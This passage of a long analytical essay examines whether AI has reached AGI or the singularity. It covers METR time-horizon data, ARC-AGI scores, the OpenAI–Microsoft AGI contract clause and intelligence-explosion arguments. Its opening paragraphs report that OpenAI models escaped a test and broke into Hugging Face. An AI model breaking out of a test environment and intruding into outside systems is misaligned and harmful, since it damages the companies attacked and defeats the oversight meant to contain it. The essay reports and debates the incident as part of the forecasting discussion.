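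Musk's post was a reply to a list of recent advances, and according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he pointed to AI systems that had hacked outside computers and solved previously unsolved mathematics problems. The best-known case was in July, when OpenAI models that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. James Barrat, who writes about the dangers of AI, thought it showed that AI had "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group replied that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. Riemer and Peter saw a gross security failure at OpenAI. They all accepted that the models had escaped but disagreed about what to call it.

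Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of the executives had defined the word, and went through its possible meanings. AI has not brought an age of abundance. It has not escaped human control, since people could still switch it off. People have not merged with machines, as Kurzweil expects they will, or lost the ability to see any distance into the future. And no machine meets Good's standard of far surpassing every person at every intellectual activity. Marcus tested this last meaning with ten tasks from a bet he had made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and by his count AI could do at most two.

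This is a good way to turn an argument about words into one about facts. Somebody who counted seven tasks instead of two would be disagreeing with Marcus about what machines can do, and they could check the list together. Marcus also claimed that the break-in would not have happened with a physical firewall or OpenAI's usual safeguards, which OpenAI could check by repeating the test with either in place.

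Riemer and Peter's argument is weaker. They state that "singularity" has a precise meaning, taken from Vinge, in which machine intelligence exceeds ours and improves itself until nobody can predict or control it. (Vinge also allowed routes that did not involve an intelligent machine.) They say the singularity has not happened, partly because machines and people cannot be ranked against each other. But if that ranking makes no sense, then "machines have surpassed us" is neither true nor false, and they cannot use the lack of a ranking to conclude that the singularity has not happened.

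Their "no" therefore has to rest on the claim that models don't improve themselves, for which they do have evidence. A language model's internal settings stay fixed while people use it, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the break-in. Models help to produce training data and code for their successors, but people start each round. Shivam considers self-improvement a threshold that anyone can check in principle, because a system either improves itself or doesn't. But a model might do 5% or 95% of the work on its successor, so a forecaster has to say how much would count.

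Some people did agree on a test first. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that two South African experts "agree on the test, not the verdict". More evidence could resolve a disagreement like theirs, but not the one between Clark and Yampolskiy.

### A contract that depended on AGI

For several years, large sums of money depended on the meaning of "AGI". Under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its main investor, Microsoft would lose some of its rights to OpenAI's models and products if OpenAI declared it had achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare early and Microsoft a reason to want a demanding definition.

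Subasioglu and Subasioglu cite a report that the companies had defined AGI as the point at which OpenAI's systems generated more than $100 billion in profit. That test is easy to check, but it measures commercial success. OpenAI could pass it by selling a modest assistant to a billion people at a profit of more than $100 each, and could fail it after building AGI if it gave the system away.

Microsoft and OpenAI reduced their dependence on the word "AGI" in stages. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that in October 2025 Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, whereas before it would have lost privileged access once AGI was officially recognised. The contract still called for an independent panel to decide whether AGI had arrived. As late as 27 February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement quoted by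 Willison (2026) that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged.

Two months later they dropped the clause. Under the April 2026 terms, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft keeps a licence until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, and the companies describe these payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The new terms remove the panel and any formal duty on OpenAI to announce AGI.

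OpenAI and Microsoft had another reason to renegotiate their contract, so the new terms are thin evidence that they tried to define AGI and gave up. The Decoder reports that OpenAI wanted to sell through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft feared would break the old contract. Still, the new terms show that the companies needed to know when the licence and the payments would end, and they could set dates for both without any theory of intelligence.

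### Getting by without a definition

People who keep using words like "AGI" can reply that vague words still have clear cases. Nobody can name the minute when evening becomes night, but midnight is night. Similarly, Simon's forecast for 1985 was wrong on any reasonable definition.

This reply worked better in 1965 than it does now. If a forecaster's range runs from 1990 to 2150, a disagreement about the test that shifts the date by twelve years hardly matters. In the Metaculus forecast of February 2025, however, the middle half of the probability spanned only eleven and a half years, about as wide as that shift. And the people arguing in 2026 were arguing about a borderline period, when machines had passed people at some tasks and were far behind at others. The reply does refute Kelly's claim that the comparison is meaningless, but it doesn't settle whether Huang or Hassabis was right.

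Another reply is that planners don't need the term AGI. An accounting firm deciding whether to take on apprentices can ask when software will prepare a company's accounts without supervision. In July 2026 more than 1,100 researchers at AI companies asked governments to prepare ways to slow AI development, in case automated AI research begins to compound faster than institutions can follow. They could state that condition without defining AGI. Aguilera Briones accepts that research on AI systems' behavior and risks can go ahead without the label.

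For particular decisions, a planner can reasonably replace "AGI" with a list of abilities. Doing so accepts most of the argument for defining terms first, since Turing likewise replaced the question of whether machines can think with a more specific test. The planner still has a smaller problem of definition, because "faster than institutions can follow" has no test yet, and a government that wanted to act on it would have to choose one.

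Finally, defenders can say that the effects of AI will arrive whether or not anybody agrees on a definition. When Hugging Face had to deal with intruders in July, its engineers had to respond whether or not the singularity had begun. This is a good reason not to postpone preparations until philosophers agree on a definition. But it doesn't help with the date, because the effects will come one at a time and somebody must still say which of them the forecast was about.

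Aguilera Briones notes that whoever defines AGI also determines when people can announce that it has arrived, and that such an announcement can change a company's value or bring regulations into force. Until April 2026, a declaration by OpenAI could have changed what Microsoft was entitled to, even if no machine had become more capable that day.

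## What the measured trends say about a human-level threshold

Anyone who uses a graph to predict when machines will reach human level has to specify where that level lies on the measured scale, a question Harris and Chalmers could leave open.

The graph that comes closest to comparing AI with people shows "time horizons", a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) by METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share the graph often mean that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

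### How METR measures a time horizon

The current version uses 228 tasks, most of them in software, such as writing a function or training a program to classify data. Each comes with a program that scores the answer. According to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), METR measures a task's length by having software engineers attempt it, usually about four times in all, and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. METR had no valid time for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few engineers succeeded, so it used an expert's value instead.

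Models then attempt the same tasks alone, around eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks AI progress.) How long the model takes doesn't matter. For each model, METR fits the curve

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*,

where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*. A more capable model has a higher *α*, and *β* says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which is zero when *p* is one half, so the 50% horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*).

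Suppose a model's horizon is 16 hours and *β* is 0.69, which means that each doubling of length halves the odds of success.

| Task length | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 96 to 1 | 99% |
| 4 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 8 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 64 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model works for 16 hours, that an employer can trust it with every shorter task, or that it is as capable as a person. The axis is in human hours, but no point on it is inherently the human level, so somebody has to choose the threshold.

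### From four minutes to sixteen hours

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 table. In March 2026, a correction lowered the more recent figures by up to 20%. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled about eight times in three years, or once every four and a half months.

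Published doubling times differ mainly because they cover different years. In its 2025 paper, METR estimated about seven months for the period since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, it re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on a revised set of tasks and put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic were about four months. The method did not build in this growth because, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, release dates play no part in fitting the curves. They don't dispute that the growth has been exponential.

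METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. When a model completes nearly everything in the test, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond the data, and a few lucky runs can change the estimate a lot. Longer tasks would fix this, but they become unaffordable at about the length where the results would start to matter for claims of human-level performance. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of skilled work, and for tasks that take a working year, it requires 100 years.

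In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at judgment than at coding.

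### Turning a horizon into a date

To get a date, a forecaster picks a task length to stand for the human level and counts the doublings needed to reach it. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to a working week of 40 hours, a month of 167 and a year of 2,000. The table does the same, assuming that the horizon was exactly 16 hours in mid-March 2026.

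| Task length | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week | 1.3 | July 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
| Working month | 3.4 | January 2027 | May 2027 | January 2028 |
| Working year | 7.0 | November 2027 | July 2028 | December 2029 |

The choice of threshold moves the predicted date about as much as the choice of trend. With a four-month doubling time, raising the threshold from a working month to a working year adds 14 months. Keeping the threshold at a working month but switching from the fastest trend to the slowest adds 12 months. Two forecasters who accept all of METR's measurements but choose different thresholds and trends could be more than three years apart.

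The choice of success rate matters just as much. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model should succeed four times in five. On the example curve, this is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so requiring 80% adds two doublings, or eight months at the four-month rate. (The technology writer Ramez Naam puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at four hours, though others have reported about three.) Requiring 99% adds 6.6 doublings, or more than two years, almost as much as going from sixteen hours to a working year. The difference matters a good deal to a firm that files tax returns, because a 50% success rate would be too low for that work.

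That last calculation relies on the far end of a fitted curve, where there is little data. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), considered a different curve, which assumes that a model is equally likely to make a fatal error in every minute of a task. Its success rate then falls exponentially with the task's length *t*, as *p* = 2^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the 50% horizon. With *T* at 16 hours, the 80% horizon is 5.2 hours, compared with 4 hours above, and the 99% horizon is 14 minutes, compared with 10 minutes. So on either curve, the tasks a model can complete dependably are much shorter than those it completes half the time.

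The starting point is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two engineers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the four-month rate. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR gave harder tasks to better engineers. If it did, long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical engineer, and real growth would be faster than the graph shows.

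Equal steps on the graph may not be equally difficult, either. Nguyen and Fithian fitted the relationship between a task's length and its difficulty to the results, requiring only that difficulty increase with length. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, while outside that range difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

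The scale's uneven difficulty helps the argument from steady improvement more than it hurts it. Models crossed the easy stretch in the two years between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the graph exaggerates their progress in that period. The twelvefold rise over the following year was faster, even though it came on the hard part of the scale. Nobody knows how difficulty grows with task length beyond 16 hours. A month-long project might be only slightly harder than a week-long one, because it is mostly more of the same work, or much harder, because an early mistake can spoil everything built on it.

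### When machines pass a human score

Some tests do have a human score. The AI researcher François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI series to measure how well a machine learns something new, which he considers to be intelligence. In ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. People averaged 60%, and in 2026 models scored above 90%.

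By then the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had made a harder one. In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the player enters a small game-like environment without instructions and has to discover the goal. People can solve all the environments, but the best model at release scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

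A harness is the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its moves. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model retains during a long game. ARC Prize sensibly regards 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, but 99.9% seems at least as relevant for a comparison with people, since human players can use their memory as they usually do.

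OpenAI described the test as saturated, but ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. ARC Prize had a good reason for not making that claim, though a sceptic might accuse it of changing the standard. A system can solve unfamiliar puzzles better than the average person and still be unable to run an office for a month.

The episode is awkward for both sides. A low score on a new test is evidently a poor guide to how long it will stay low. In March a critic could have cited 0.5% against a perfect human record as proof that the current method lacked something basic, but six months later that inference looked very poor. The argument from steady improvement, however, depends on progress towards everything people can do, and machines have now passed the human score on one test after another without reaching that point. Some of the rise may also come from companies working on the kinds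 of problem that a famous test contains.

### Scales without people

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale, with no point marked as human level. Epoch AI assumes that each model has an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and that a model's score depends on the gap between them. It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the published scores. GPT-4 gets about 126 on this scale, GPT-5 gets 150 and GPT-6 Astra gets 167. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

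The points have no meaning outside the index. If Epoch added a thousand to every ability and every difficulty, the gaps between them and all the predicted scores would stay the same. As Nguyen and Fithian note, Epoch can combine so many tests because it doesn't tie the result to anything external, such as how long tasks take people. Nobody can say whether an average person belongs at 140 or 240. Giving people the same benchmarks wouldn't settle it, since someone who fails the graduate physics questions may still do her job better than any model.

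Forecasters can convert index scores into task lengths. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, which agrees well with METR's estimate. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used a similar conversion to estimate that the strongest available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. But his estimate is inferred from other tests, and it assumes that the rule still holds for tasks longer than those METR could measure.

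AI companies also keep versions of the index. OpenAI's rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real gain.

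Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure can show whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down. Such a measure would need units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same change in temperature. Benchmark scores can rank models but can't measure how far apart they are. This is a strong objection to predicted dates, but a much weaker one to the claim that machines will eventually catch up, which requires only a ranking.

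Perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki has proposed as a shared measure, shows how misleading a scale can be. It measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training alone. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and lower is better. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same on OpenAI's graph, despite being nearly three years apart. By contrast, GPT-5 was already sixty times ahead of GPT-4 on METR's scale.

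Comparing people and models on perplexity does not help locate a human-level threshold. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people are worse than quite small language models at predicting the next token, so by this measure machines passed humans before models could hold a decent conversation. Yudkowsky commented on OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level, and nobody has done so for the ECI either.

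### Tests and real work

Tests can understate or overstate a model's ability. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming, has 500 problems taken from real software projects. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 that models often failed. At least 82 of these (59.4%) had checks that rejected correct solutions, so a perfect programmer could have lost up to 16 percentage points. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. When scores level off near the top of such a test, the reason may only be that the remaining problems are faulty.

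A more serious worry is that progress depends on how easily a computer can check the answer. Companies train models by rewarding correct results, which is simple in programming and mathematics and hard when success is vague or takes months to appear. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. A program could score all of METR's original tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a coarser version of the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer, because AI ability varies so much between kinds of task.

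METR's November update tested judgment directly. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. There was some movement, though: the newest models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design within a year. (How a design can be borderline acceptable and still not useful, the summary doesn't explain.)

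The results were no better on ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave real tasks from Epoch AI to six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. This is the clearest example so far of a model leading the ECI but still falling short of a particular group of people at their own jobs.

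The best evidence about a trend in real work comes from OpenAI, which estimates how often its agents complete research tasks for its staff without help. The update in *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that between March and October the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam's view that the trend was flat rested on the first figures, published in September. Success varied widely by type of work, with agents completing 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users.

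Naam still thinks forecasters have misread the situation. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after a generous adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. The METR horizons converted from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times capable engineers who are new to the problem, while a specialist may need only a tenth as long. That still leaves a three- to fourfold gap, and Naam finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI is growing much more slowly than forecast.

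Both descriptions of OpenAI's data can be right, because they concern different success rates. If we treat the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long and draw a curve of the kind METR uses through them, we get the following results.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

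The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon grew more slowly, at a pace that would double it in about nineteen months. Agents got much better at long tasks but hardly more dependable on short ones, perhaps because many failures come from kinds of work that agents still do badly, largely regardless of length. The calculation is very rough. It extends a line through two points to task lengths well outside them, and OpenAI's researchers may have given the agents harder tasks as they improved, which would hide some of the progress.

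### A measurement that would decide

A gap between tests and real work doesn't refute the argument from steady improvement. If both horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap means that real work trails tests by about 20 months. The critics' argument requires the gap to keep growing, so that success on tests never turns into dependable work. OpenAI's figures support the optimists at 50% and the critics at 80%. But seven months of data from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, can't show which pattern will last.

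A fixed set of real jobs could. Researchers would collect several hundred pieces of work from many firms, from ten minutes to a month long, and include work that no program can score. They would keep the set secret so that nobody could train on it. Employees and models would both do the jobs, and reviewers would grade the results without knowing who had produced them. Repeating this every six months would give a human line as well as a trend, because the employees would have a success rate of their own. (METR counts only people's successful attempts when it measures length, so its graph doesn't show how often a skilled person fails.)

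The two sides expect results different enough that even crude measurements could distinguish them. From a starting point of 16 minutes in October 2026, the 80% horizon will pass two hours by October 2027 if it doubles every four months. If it continues at the pace of the past seven months, it will be about 25 minutes.

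## Whether human-level machines would soon surpass us

Even if a model matched human performance on a test of real jobs, people would still disagree about how soon it would surpass us. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that going from human level to superintelligence would very probably take between minutes and years, not decades. People who expect a fast transition usually argue that machines would take over the work of improving machines.

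Turing suspected in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, predicted an "explosion" once machines could design better machines.

### Good's argument

The version that people usually quote comes from Good's later paper on the ultraintelligent machine. With one step that Chalmers made explicit, it runs as follows:

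1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. People designed the first one, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The same holds for each successor, so machines soon leave human intelligence far behind.

The first premise is a definition, and the second is hard to deny. Step 4 is less secure. Good compared the machine with any one person, but thousands of people, building on decades of earlier work, would have designed it. A machine could outdo every engineer in a company and still not outdo the company. (Its owner could answer this by running thousands of copies.)

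Step 5 leaves open how much better each successor would be and how long it would take to build, and the speed of any explosion depends on both.

Good's argument also starts at a later stage than people often assume. It begins with an ultraintelligent machine, which by definition already far surpasses us, so it can't show that a machine merely equal to us would soon surpass us.

### Getting ahead without self-improvement

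Chalmers defined two stages beyond AI, his term for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He expected each of the two to follow the previous stage "soon after", by which he meant within decades.

Machines could surpass the average person without any feedback, and in some respects they would already be ahead when they reached human level. A machine that matches us at its weakest skill will probably be far better than us at its strongest. The office machine in the earlier example took twelve years to match people at physical tasks, and it was better than them at desk tasks the whole time.

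Cheaper hardware would add to this lead. Suppose a machine does the work of one average accountant for one accountant's salary. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every sixteen months, roughly its pace between 1999 and 2022, the same money will rent about 180 copies ten years later, even if nobody improves the software. The owner might instead run one copy much faster. I. J. Good thought computers might switch a million times faster than the brain, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, though he also thought an ultraintelligent machine would have to do many things at once.

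Having more workers is different from having a better mind. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated online under the guidance of four strong players. Eliezer Yudkowsky attributes the crowd's defeat to the slowness of human speech, and copies of a program could exchange information much faster. But Chalmers treats speed as separate from intelligence, and by his definition 180 average accountants are still AI and not AI+. The distinction would hardly matter to a rival firm, but it matters for problems that no average person could solve in any amount of time.

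Chalmers's argument that AI would lead to AI+, meaning AI above human level, requires an extendible method, one that can be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain more exactly doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original either. Learning algorithms are usually extendible, because engineers can improve the algorithm or train it for longer. Chalmers saw little reason to think that human intelligence is at the limit of what is possible or of what we can build.

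This is a reasonable case for machines somewhat better than the best people, and it does not depend on machines designing their successors. AI++ is much harder to reach this way.

### The proportionality thesis

For the last stage Chalmers assumed what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains halve each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

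Chalmers had little evidence for the thesis. He pointed out that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person seems small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) replied that this example shows the returns to greater ability at only one point, the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He also noted that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but still could not have designed a computer. Both replies are right. Someone could accept that the early returns were high and still expect them to fall.

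Chalmers showed that the argument works without a general measure of intelligence, as long as some ability, such as programming, helps machines build others with more of that ability. Other abilities would then improve only as far as they depend on programming, so an explosion in programming ability might leave a machine no better at settling a dispute between two clients.

### When feedback accelerates

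Bostrom's 2014 book put the question in a formula:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*.

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is optimisation power, the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and *R* is recalcitrance, the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If a team puts in 100 researcher-months each month and each further unit takes 20, the system gains 5 units a month. It would gain 10 if each unit took only 10 researcher-months, or if the system itself started to contribute as much as the team.

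Now suppose the system does all the work of improving itself, so that *O* rises in proportion to *I*. If recalcitrance stays the same, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the system gains the same amount every month. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential.

Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1, where *r* is the number of times capability doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Capability here means how much research the machines can do in a month. To double it, the machines must multiply the total effort by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last. But the machines also work twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last, which is a shorter time only if *r* is above 1.

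| Doubling of capability | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Second | 8.5 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| Third | 6 months | 1 year | 4 years |
| Tenth | 16 days | 1 year | 512 years |
| All ten together | 3.3 years | 10 years | 1,023 years |

Ten doublings make a machine about a thousand times as capable. With *r* at 2, all later doublings would happen within about six weeks of the tenth, so any limit would have to come from something outside the equation.

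Machines could still improve quickly if *r* fell slightly short of this condition. At *r* = 1 their progress does not accelerate, but they still improve a thousandfold in a decade. At *r* = 0.8 the same improvement takes about 25 years, which most people would still call fast. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that *r* was about 0.8 for chess programs. Nobody has a comparably clean estimate for AI research as a whole.

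Bostrom made a much stronger assumption than *r* = 2. He supposed that a constant effort had been doubling the system's capability every 18 months, as Moore's law and better software might suggest, so that recalcitrance fell as 1/*I*. He then added the system's own effort to that of its makers. Thorstad reports that in this model intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by about month 18, and goes to infinity in that month.

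Readers sympathetic to Bostrom had doubts too. *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a post for an online reading group on the book, judged the case for a fast takeoff weak. It argued that spare hardware and unread text might each give a new system a sudden boost, but only once, and that both had probably been used up already. That case therefore had to depend on a huge increase in effort.

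### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but he objects to the claim that they would then quickly become many times more intelligent. He considers this claim extraordinary enough to need extraordinary evidence. As a caution, he cites the world's population, which grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a well-known model published in 1960 predicted it would become infinite in 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion and growing more slowly.

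He also argues that good ideas get harder to find because people find the easy ones first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014, but by the end the same progress took eighteen times as much research as at the start. This refutes Bostrom's assumption of constant effort.

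Falling research productivity doesn't refute an explosion, however, because ideas can get harder to find while *r* stays well above 1. Over the same 43 years, research effort rose eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so *r* was about 5. If transistor count were equivalent to research ability, and nothing else held the work up, chip research by machines would accelerate sharply. Thorstad mentions that some models of explosive growth already include falling research productivity.

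His best answer is that transistor count does not measure research ability. The number of transistors on leading chips rose 33 million times in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding.

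This evidence is weaker than it looks, at least for chess and Go. Elo points measure players' strength in these games, and each 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds. Neither Elo nor the odds measure how much more research a machine would do. More hardware also lets a company run more copies, which increases the amount of research even if no copy is cleverer, as long as the copies can divide the work.

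Bottlenecks may be the harder problem. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be hurried, the whole process gets only ten times faster. AI companies have to wait for experiments to run, and chip designers have to wait for factories, electricity and materials. Thorstad adds that the transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These limits make an explosion within days very unlikely if it depends on new hardware, but they are less of an obstacle if it takes twenty years or comes from better software on existing chips.

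The computer scientist Toby Walsh made several similar objections in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017), including that gains may shrink towards a limit. He also distinguished the ability to do a task from the ability to improve at doing it. A program that translates well may be useless at designing translation programs. This is a good objection to treating all progress in AI as progress towards self-improvement, but researchers can now test it directly by giving AI systems AI research tasks.

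Walsh also argued from computational complexity. If the number of steps needed to solve a problem doubles with each added item, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. This limit applies to exact solutions, but people who plan delivery routes or design machines usually accept a good solution instead of the best one, so a machine could far surpass them without solving any of these problems exactly.

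### Chollet and the setting of intelligence

François Chollet, who later devised the ARC-AGI tests, denied in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion was possible. In his view, a brain works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an upbringing and a culture. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and noted that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. He also argued that civilisation as a whole designs AI, so a single machine could design its successor "no more than any of us can".

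Yudkowsky answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world presents only a small and orderly selection of these problems. In his example, a rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 works only for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails, soon does nearly as well for that coin and also learns the bias of any other, so it is more general in every way that matters for predicting coin tosses. He likewise considered humans more general than octopuses because humans have walked on the Moon.

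He thought Chollet's comparison with gifted people equally unconvincing, because all human brains are so similar in size and design. Even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, and someone who studied only chimpanzees would wrongly conclude that no animal could. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go in three days without human culture or recorded games, and surpassed what people had worked out over many centuries.

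The Go example refutes the general claim that one system can't outdo a civilisation's accumulated work. It is less helpful on AI research, because a computer can play millions of games of Go and score each one exactly, while testing an idea for training a language model may take weeks of computing.

Chollet also argued that this kind of feedback already exists. Science produces tools that speed up science, yet he thought scientific progress had been roughly linear, because bottlenecks appear whenever one part improves. MIRI's page gives two replies. The first is that world economic output has grown exponentially, so feedback does not have to result in linear growth. The second is that if researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, experiments might limit the speedup in progress to only fifty times, but that would still be an enormous change. The figure of fifty is a guess, and exponential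 growth, which is the *r* = 1 case in the table, falls short of an explosion.

Chollet's essay gives good reasons to expect friction in self-improvement, but none to expect that friction will always prevent an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky has not shown that self-improvement would overcome it, either. He said at the outset that he was judging Chollet's arguments, not making the full case for an explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he calls the return on reinvested intelligence an open problem.

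### AI research by AI in 2026

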